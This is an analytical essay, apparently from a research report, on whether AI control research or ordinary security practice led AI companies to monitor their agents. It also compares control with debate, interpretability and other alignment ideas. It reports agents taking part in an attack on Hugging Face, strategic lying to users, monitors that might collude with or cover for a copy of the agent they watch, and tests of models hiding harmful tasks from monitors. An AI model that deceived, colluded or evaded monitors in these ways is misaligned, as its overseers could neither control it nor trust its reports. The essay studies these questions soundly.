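Many security practitioners saw the incidents of 2026 as a failure to take basic precautions. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI and Anthropic should have watched their agents' network traffic more closely. Avery Pennarun, chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, said that little of this was new to people in security. According to Inc. Russia, he thought companies should control agents on the same principles they use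 for ordinary users' network access. Both outlets published his remarks in translation, so his exact emphasis is uncertain.

Pennarun's company, Tailscale, sells access control, so he has a commercial interest in it. Tailscale also has closer ties to AI safety research than his comments might suggest. In February 2026 it joined Apollo Research in launching Watcher, a monitor for coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) presents Watcher as a tool for "AI Oversight & Control", but most of the faults it mentions, such as deleted data, sloppy code and security holes, would worry any manager. The only one that comes close to scheming is that agents strategically lie to their users.

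Flynn gave Kahn a more detailed argument that existing methods fall short. Many companies grant access by role, so a systems administrator can open things that a receptionist can't. Some now give an agent the same permissions as the employee it works for. That approach fails when nobody is sure whom an agent is working for, or when one agent does tasks that belong to several roles. Flynn wants permissions to depend on the task, so that an agent could open a database for one job and be refused a few minutes later during another. A monitor would compare the agent's behaviour with what is normal for each task and cut off access when the agent departed from it.

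That may be difficult to build, but the principle is not new. In 2020 NIST published guidance on "zero trust", a way of designing networks so that no user or device is trusted merely for being inside the network. Under it, a company decides on access session by session and can take recent behaviour into account. So, whether or not agents scheme, Pennarun is mostly right about the principles of access control, and Flynn is right that applying them to agents takes new engineering.

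Some people with a security background do think the field has fallen behind. *The security industry is unprepared for AI agents* (Deslandes, 2026) reports Luke Hinds's view that agents have outpaced the older approach of defending a perimeter. Hinds has worked on trust in software for two decades and now runs a company called nolabs, so, like Pennarun, he may have a commercial interest in this view.

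The newsletter article *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* takes a position between the two camps. It agrees with security practitioners that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and argues that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it rejects the idea that companies need only apply thirty-year-old methods. It predicts that those methods will fail against more capable agents, so companies will have to invest in better ones. The article also defines AI control as security for AI agents in general. Under that definition a sandbox counts as control, and there is little reason to divide credit between control research and ordinary security. The division matters more if control means safeguards designed to hold against a system that is trying to defeat them, since engineers were building sandboxes long before anyone proposed that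 standard for AI agents.

### A guard that might be disloyal

The idea that a monitor might side with the agent it watches has the best claim to be control research's own. Accountants have long known that two dishonest employees can defeat separation of duties by working together, but Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that AI changes how likely this is. If 1 per cent of a company's employees are disloyal and it picks two at random, the chance that both are disloyal is about 1 in 10,000. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and every copy shares its aims, the chance that both the agent and a monitor built from the same model are scheming is still 1 in 100. The second copy therefore adds no protection against scheming, though it may still catch mistakes.

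By 2026 people outside control research were making the same point. Dawn Song, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that if a monitor protects its peer, "the entire oversight architecture breaks." Willison worried that a malicious AI might suspect that another was watching and try to fool it. These remarks came more than two years after Redwood's first paper, so we can't tell from them whether the idea had spread from control research or occurs readily to anyone who thinks about AI models watching each other.

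The problem also came up in practice when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had so much data to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that the investigators did not think this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. In a case described by Semafor, one AI analyst did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was the message board where the agents had been planning. This looks like a misreading rather than disloyalty, but someone who saw only the second analyst's verdict could not have told which it was.

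Safeguards against collusion are the most distinctive contribution of control research, but they are among the least adopted. No company is publicly known to have a working one.

### Causes other than either field

Some of companies' reasons for monitoring agents owed little to Redwood or to security manuals. One came from their own research on the chain of thought. OpenAI's researchers had used one model to read another's reasoning months before the company began monitoring its coding agents, and they could easily have thought of using such a tool on agents in daily use.

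Shah and Farquhar recall that when their team at Google DeepMind began experimental work on monitoring, they mostly heard that the chain of thought was unreliable and therefore of little use. They thought this was true mainly of easy tasks, which a model can do without writing its reasoning down. On a hard enough task, the model needs the written reasoning to get the answer, so a monitor can learn something from reading it. The team tested this argument and found support for it. If companies lose the ability to read a model's reasoning, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely next on AI control.

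They therefore treat control partly as a fallback, although the company's roadmap counts reading the chain of thought among its control measures. How much credit control research gets for this work depends on which description one accepts. Either way, the work came from a safety team worried about misaligned models, so ordinary security gains little credit even if control research loses some.

The spread of agents that act on their own probably mattered more. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, such as editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of the tools agents used. OpenAI switched on its monitor near the end of that period. A company whose software can delete files wants to know when it does, whether or not the company worries about scheming.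 In his talk *Agent Observability*, Daniel Nadasi of Google gives other such reasons for monitoring agents, including debugging, regulatory compliance and measuring whether agents finish their tasks.

Companies that don't develop frontier models have also started monitoring their agents. The newsletter tl;dr sec, in *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR*, points to a paper and free software from Uber for monitoring agents, and to work by Cloudflare and 1Password on least privilege for agents. According to Cadena 3, the start-up investor Y Combinator has funded 106 companies that work on observing AI systems. The comparison between agents and disloyal staff was also familiar before Google DeepMind published its roadmap. Three months earlier, in March 2026, the security journalist Brian Krebs wrote in Krebs on Security (2026) that agents were blurring the line between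 trusted co-worker and insider threat.

Some of this demand may be an effect of safety research. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that Scale AI tests agents for clients such as consultancies and mortgage lenders, and that its testers play misaligned agents as well as hackers and trolls. A mortgage lender would probably not have asked for that in 2023. But most of the scenarios IT Brew describes are commercial or legal, such as an agent granting a loan on illegal terms.

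Public incidents explain the timing of only some changes. The attack on Hugging Face came too late to explain why OpenAI started monitoring its coding agents, but it is the best explanation for the rapid expansion of monitoring that followed. Control researchers had long asked for broad coverage, and OpenAI provided it within weeks of the incident.

### Sorting the practices

One way to divide the credit is to ask whether a security team or someone who assumes the agent is scheming would have recommended each practice before companies adopted it. The security team in this comparison knows about outside attackers and disloyal employees but treats an agent as software with a user account. Someone who assumes the agent is scheming expects it to look for ways around its safeguards and expects its copies to share its aims.

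| Practice | Example | Who would have predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and limits on network access | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Both |
| Restricting what agents can open or change | Google DeepMind | Both |
| Recording agents' actions and reviewing them automatically | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | Both |
| Alerting staff and pausing suspicious work | OpenAI | Both |
| Staging attacks to test a monitor | OpenAI | Both |
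| Protecting devices and resisting prompt injection | Google DeepMind | Security alone |
| Testing whether a model can hide a harmful task from a monitor | Anthropic, Meta | Scheming assumption alone |
| Strengthening safeguards as a model gets better at evading them | Google DeepMind | Scheming assumption alone |
| Using weaker models as monitors | Anthropic | Scheming assumption alone, unless the reason is cost |
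| Declining to train a model against its monitor | OpenAI, Anthropic | Scheming assumption alone, unless the reason is ordinary cheating |
| Reading the chain of thought and internal activity | OpenAI | Neither in particular |

The last row fits neither group because the practice depends on seeing a model's internal activity, and nobody has that kind of access to a human employee's mind. Machine learning researchers found ways to use this activity, some of them while working on problems other than scheming. For example, Shah and Farquhar's team helped put probes of it into production to stop people from misusing Gemini.

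Two of the practices that seem to depend on the scheming assumption have good ordinary explanations. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews internal use with models weaker than the ones being monitored. Trusted monitoring requires this, but weaker models are also cheaper, so a company with millions of transcripts to read would have reason to use them anyway. The same article reports that Anthropic does not train its models against the monitor that looks for cheating in its training data. OpenAI has a similar rule. Such a rule also keeps a monitor useful against ordinary cheating, so researchers could want one without believing in scheming.

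That leaves two practices that would be hard to explain without the assumption that a model might be scheming. Both are important, but one is a test and the other is a plan for adding safeguards later. If companies dropped both, all their sandboxes and monitors would still be running, but the companies would know much less about whether the monitors could catch a model that was trying to avoid them.

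Counting rows would be a poor way to turn this into a percentage, since splitting "restricting what agents can open or change" into five kinds of restriction would add four rows to security's side. The sorting is more useful as a guide to which evidence matters. Suppose a historian thinks at first that there is a 50 per cent chance that control research shaped a company's safeguards. If it did, the company is 95 per cent likely to keep logs of its agents' actions, and if it didn't, 90 per cent likely. Finding the logs raises the historian's estimate only to 51 per cent:

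0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51

Now suppose that the company tests whether its monitor would cover for another copy of the same model. An influenced company might do this 40 per cent of the time and an uninfluenced one 5 per cent of the time. Finding such a test raises the estimate to 89 per cent:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05) = 0.89

These probabilities are invented, but they show why even a long list of security measures at an AI company provides almost no evidence about the influence of control research.

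Comparing the companies also suggests that closeness to control research is not what led them to monitor widely. Anthropic had a dedicated control team by early 2025, and Fabien Roger, a co-author of Redwood's 2023 paper, had joined the company from Redwood. Yet Anthropic claims less monitoring coverage than OpenAI, which chose a powerful monitor, contrary to what control researchers recommend. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic's ties to control research may have done more for its tests and risk reports, which use the field's methods.

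Control research probably led companies to start monitoring only slightly earlier, perhaps by a few months, and did more to change how they test their monitors and plan for stronger models. Under the earlier formula for credit, most of its benefit would come from a better chance of catching a serious case, not from extra months of monitoring. So far that benefit may be small, whichever field deserves the credit. Diario TI reports that when METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of the safeguards. If later models become able to hide what they are doing, the work on testing could prove far more valuable than the monitors that any security team would have installed.

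### Evidence that would settle it

Dated design documents would be the best evidence of how much OpenAI's monitor owes to control research. Its engineers presumably wrote down what the monitor was for before they switched it on around October 2025. If they listed only deleted files, leaked passwords and cheating on tests, a security or engineering team could have written the document without control research. If they discussed collusion and explained why they preferred a powerful monitor to a weaker trusted one, they had probably read control research and rejected part of it.

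Staff moves are easier to trace from outside, but harder to interpret. Roger's move shows one way that ideas could have reached Anthropic from Redwood, but not whether he persuaded the company to take up control or it hired him because it already wanted to. A historian would need to know when Anthropic approved the work, who argued for it, and whether the plans changed after he arrived. The same questions apply to Shlegeris and Greenblatt's part in Google DeepMind's roadmap. Comparing their dated comments on a draft with the versions before and after could answer them quickly.

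Companies without links to control research offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Uber is a promising candidate, provided that its engineers built their monitoring tools without talking to control researchers or borrowing from AI companies that had. If they arrived at logging, least privilege and automatic review at about the same time as OpenAI, control research was probably not needed for these. If they also asked whether a monitor might cover for a copy of itself, without having heard of AI control, the field would deserve much less credit for its most distinctive idea.

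## Was control taken up faster than other theory-led alignment ideas, and why?

AI companies adopted distinctive parts of control within about two and a half years of Redwood's first control paper. By October 2025 Anthropic was testing whether a model could hide a harmful task from a monitor, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind included a trusted monitor in its plans. Ordinary security doesn't explain either practice well, so both count as uptake of control even if sandboxes and logs are credited entirely to security engineers. Four other lines of theory-led work began earlier, and most have had less practical use.

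### Debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, with each rewarded for winning. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the best way to win is to be honest, even about questions the judge could not answer alone.

In one of their examples, Alice, one of the debaters, states how many prime numbers there are below about a million (2²⁰). The judge can't count them, but Alice must also say how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They keep halving the range, and after 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle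 any problem in PSPACE, a large class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. They presented this as an analogy, not as a forecast of what real models and people would manage.

Language models were too weak in 2018 to test debate in ordinary conversation, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Debaters took turns revealing pixels to a simple classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

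Much of the later work fixed problems in the theory. The 2018 version assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. Another problem is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones, leaving its opponent unable to find the one with the mistake. Shah and Farquhar report progress with a design in which the opponent gives a probability for each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but cannot do so because of the confusion it created.

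Debate has had academic success. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reports that a debate paper its participants contributed to won a best paper award in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) outlines how a company might use debate to argue that a research agent would not sabotage its work. The argument requires that an agent that debates well is also honest and stays honest after release, and it depends on unsolved research problems. Researchers were still developing the theory in 2026, when *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) and the more critical *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) appeared.

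Google DeepMind has a team working on ways for weak overseers to train strong models. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that the team had put most of its effort into experiments on debate but had not yet published them. No company has said that it trains a released model this way.

### Eliciting latent knowledge and agent foundations

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined model that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever had happened. The model might know about the tampering when people did not. Simply training it to answer questions may not help, because people can reward only the answers they believe. Wherever people can check, a model that reports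 what it knows gives the same answers as one that reports what people would conclude.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit that published the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies. In one round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals and awarded eight people a total of $70,000. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes work on the problem outside ARC. In 2023 Redwood Research built a test for a closely related problem, detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall that simple methods did better than they had expected, and Greenblatt doubts that the paper on this work will be worth much unless somebody follows it up. Companies don't yet have a general solution to adopt.

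Agent foundations is even more abstract. Its researchers use mathematics and philosophy to ask what an agent is, and what it means for one to have goals or to trust another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out a programme of this kind in 2014. MATS says its track for this work aims for durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models.

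Google DeepMind does some related theory. Shah and Farquhar report a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, which an observer could identify from the agent's behavior. They hope to develop practical tools from this, but haven't described any safeguard that uses it.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. An ambitious goal for this work dates from about 2019, when Evan Hubinger described the researcher Chris Olah's hope of turning whole models into code that people could understand.

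Redwood tried something similar before it worked on control. Greenblatt studied how small language models decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". He found many small rules that adjusted one another, and no easy way to write them down. Shlegeris worked on a way to score explanations of how models work. When Redwood scored explanations it had thought were good, the results were unimpressive.

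Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar disappointment. In August 2024 it was concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features in the hope that people can say what each one represents. The team tried them on practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations when researchers had no idea what was going on, but that simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect.

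One of these simpler tools is the linear probe, the most basic kind of activation probe, which academic researchers introduced in 2016. Probes need little extra computation because they read activity the model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed more elaborate probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probe did about as well as asking the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each request, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They also tried using the probe for clear cases and Gemini for the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margin of error was wide.

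Google has since put probes into the public version of Gemini, and OpenAI uses them as the first layer of its system for monitoring agents. Interpretability has therefore reached production through a ten-year-old tool that doesn't require decoding a whole model. Google's probes are meant to stop people from misusing Gemini, not to catch a scheming model, and the new techniques did little against attackers who adapted.

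The bracketed numbers in the table are the levels of evidence used earlier for company adoption, from 1 (citing the research) to 8 (a measured reduction in harm).

| Line of work | Starting point | Most advanced company use documented in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2023 | Monitoring of most internal agent activity at OpenAI (5) |
| Interpretability | 2019 | Probes in production at Google and OpenAI (4) |
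| Debate | 2018 | Research experiments (3) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2021 | No clear use in a safeguard |
| Agent foundations | 2014 | No clear use in a safeguard |

Control's rating is generous, since OpenAI could have built its monitor without control research. Control was much faster than debate if we count from when somebody published a method that others could test, which was 2018 for debate and 2023 for control. This is a fairer starting point than Bostrom's tripwires in 2014. If control began then, it took about 11 years to reach OpenAI's coding agents, longer than the eight years debate has had so far.

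### What control had in its favour

Control began with a practical question from Ajeya Cotra, who, as Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall, asked them at a meeting what they would do if they had to align AI systems right now. Nearly all the promising methods they could state clearly were ways to stop a model from doing something, detect when it did, or have other systems check it. The first paper then took two or three people about four months. Shlegeris thinks they were lucky to find a setting so easy to study. A follow-up on agents took 16 or 17 months.

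Control was also easier to adopt because a company can add a monitor without retraining the model it watches. Debate is a training method, so a company would have to change how it makes its main product to adopt it. That is a serious obstacle, but companies overcome it when they have enough to gain. Researchers concerned with alignment also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Christiano and Amodei were among those who published an influential version in 2017. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT in 2022 because it made the model far more useful, and other large developers use it too.

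Researchers can test control on existing models and measure the results. Greenblatt says this appealed to Redwood because it makes it easier to improve a method and to show others that it works. He now thinks they somewhat overrated this advantage. Sparse autoencoders could also be tested on existing models, and the results led Google DeepMind to spend its time on other things. Companies can decide sooner about a method that is easy to test, but they may decide against it.

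Control also suited security teams, which already knew how to run monitoring systems and respond to alerts. Debate, by contrast, would need the cooperation of the people who train a company's main models. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that carrying out safety work within a company's competing constraints was a bigger challenge than working out what work to do. Even the probes in Gemini were complicated to add because they affected many parts of Google's systems. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's Frontier Safety Framework with getting that work started well before the company needed it.

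Finally, Redwood published its control paper shortly before agents became common, whereas researchers proposed debate as an alignment method before language models could debate. Better models may partly explain why Google DeepMind's team has recently put more effort into debate experiments.

Control had all five of these advantages and agent foundations had almost none, so comparing the two can't show how much each advantage mattered. Ideas with only some of the advantages are more informative. Probes and sparse autoencoders both work on existing models without retraining, but probes were better at a task Google needed done. Human feedback required retraining, and companies adopted it anyway because it improved their products. Being useful for something a company already wants therefore seems to matter more than being easy to install.

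### Demand or theory?

If usefulness matters most, perhaps companies adopted control because it met their needs, and theory had little to do with it. *ControlConf 2026* gives an example that fits this view. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a model, rather than the user, decides whether to permit each action. This looks like control, but saving users from approving every command is reason enough to build it.

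The uneven adoption of control is better evidence for the same view. Redwood's early work covered both monitoring in general and the danger of collusion, but companies are known to have adopted only monitoring. Collusion has not yet caused them any known trouble. The two ideas came from the same researchers at about the same time, so the quality or age of the theory doesn't easily explain why only one spread. Collusion is also harder to deal with, but lack of demand is probably a large part of the reason.

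Still, demand better explains why companies adopt something than what they have available to adopt. Google DeepMind's team started its monitoring experiments before they were needed. A company that waits until the need is obvious may have to improvise. Greenblatt mentions a sceptical view, which he associates with Christiano, that people mostly reinvent useful ideas without reading the people who had them first. That is plausible for a basic monitor, but less so for a test of whether a model can evade one.

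Debate may be a better test of the two views. Companies will increasingly need to judge work that their staff can't check. If companies adopt something like the design in which debaters assign probabilities, theorists will have solved the problem before most companies had it. If companies instead improvise a different method that works as well, demand will have been enough to produce a solution without the theory.

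### Is control too applied to count?

Redwood's history gives some support to the objection that control was never really theory. In Redwood's early years, Greenblatt spent a while on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, a proposed way to train models to behave well even on inputs nobody can construct in advance. He did this without working with actual models, and it was unsuccessful. Shlegeris remembers hoping that theorists at ARC would make enough progress within a couple of months to point to a good solution to alignment. Work on control began after those hopes had faded.

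Control's founders mainly contributed a distinction between techniques meant to stop a model from becoming misaligned and techniques meant to work even if the model is misaligned. Shlegeris says that safety researchers were often unclear about which kind a technique was supposed to be. Redwood chose the second kind, so it could say exactly what a safeguard had to withstand and then test it. This required an argument about systems that did not yet exist, though not a theorem.

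Whether control counts as theory-led therefore depends on what "theory" means. Control qualifies if theory means deciding what to build by reasoning before the evidence is in. If theory means formal results, the relevant cases are debate, agent foundations and ARC's work, and none of these is clearly the basis for a safeguard that a company uses.

Google DeepMind's team has also moved towards applied work. Shah and Farquhar write that it used to favour conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligence, and avoided Gemini's immediate priorities. It now looks for projects that should carry over to future systems but can also be put into production with the Gemini teams. The change may reflect sound judgement about which research is valuable, or what a company with a product finds easiest to support.

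### One success among many attempts

Even if every claim about control's influence is true, one success picked out with hindsight is a poor guide to how often conceptual research reaches practice, because estimating that rate also requires counting the failures. Suppose researchers produce 20 conceptual ideas, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reaching practice. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64 per cent. If each idea has a 20 per cent chance, that figure rises to 99 per cent. Learning only that at least one idea succeeded therefore favours the 20 per cent rate by about 1.5 to 1, whereas learning that exactly one succeeded would favour the 5 per cent rate by more than 6 to 1.

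Redwood's history is a poor basis for counting failed ideas, since its failures have an audience largely because control did well. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are unusually frank about those failures, which include disappointing work on adversarial training and interpretability, and theory that led to nothing. Redwood had shrunk from about 20 people, many of them interns, to four full-time staff by the time it wrote the control paper. A similar group that never had such a success might have closed without anyone recording what it had tried.

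One large success can make up for many failures, so a low success rate would not prove that conceptual research is a poor use of effort. Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, makes this argument in *Returning to ARC*. ARC now tries to explain mechanically why neural networks behave as they do, and he gives it about a 10 per cent chance of meeting its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks its work over the next few years might reduce the risk from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. Ten independent projects with the same odds would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. These are his own estimates, in a post that invites people to work for him, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

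Christiano also sees ARC's plan as a backup. He guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC's work is meant for that case, its absence from companies' systems in 2026 shows little about its value. Judging ideas by present adoption favours those that address problems companies already have.

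A fair sample of theory-led alignment ideas would start from lists that people made before they knew the outcomes. A good candidate is *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), which includes a proposal to combine debate with tools that let each debater inspect the other's internal workings. Redwood launched control as a research programme three years later, so the sample also needs lists from other years. Two options are Google DeepMind's August 2024 description of its safety team's work and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers many organisations.

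A comparison of Google DeepMind's 2024 and 2026 summaries is already a very small forward-looking study. Within two years the team had turned away from sparse autoencoders, while its work on frontier safety had spread to many other teams at Google. But the team wrote both summaries, and what it left out could change these findings. A larger study would need people outside the organisations to trace each idea, including unpublished work.

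The sample should include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which people easily forget because it became ordinary engineering, and ideas that companies use under another name. The investigators should allow each idea the same number of years to be adopted, and they should define adoption before they look at the evidence. Otherwise they could count any probe as a success for interpretability, or any sandbox as a success for control.

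The study would also have to record how much work went into each idea, because one idea that a company uses could come from three people working for four months or from a large team working for eight years. Finally, it would need a comparison group of safety projects that began with faults in existing systems. If one in 20 conceptual ideas reached practice, that would be a poor record compared with one in five of the other projects for the same amount of work, but a good one compared with one in 50.
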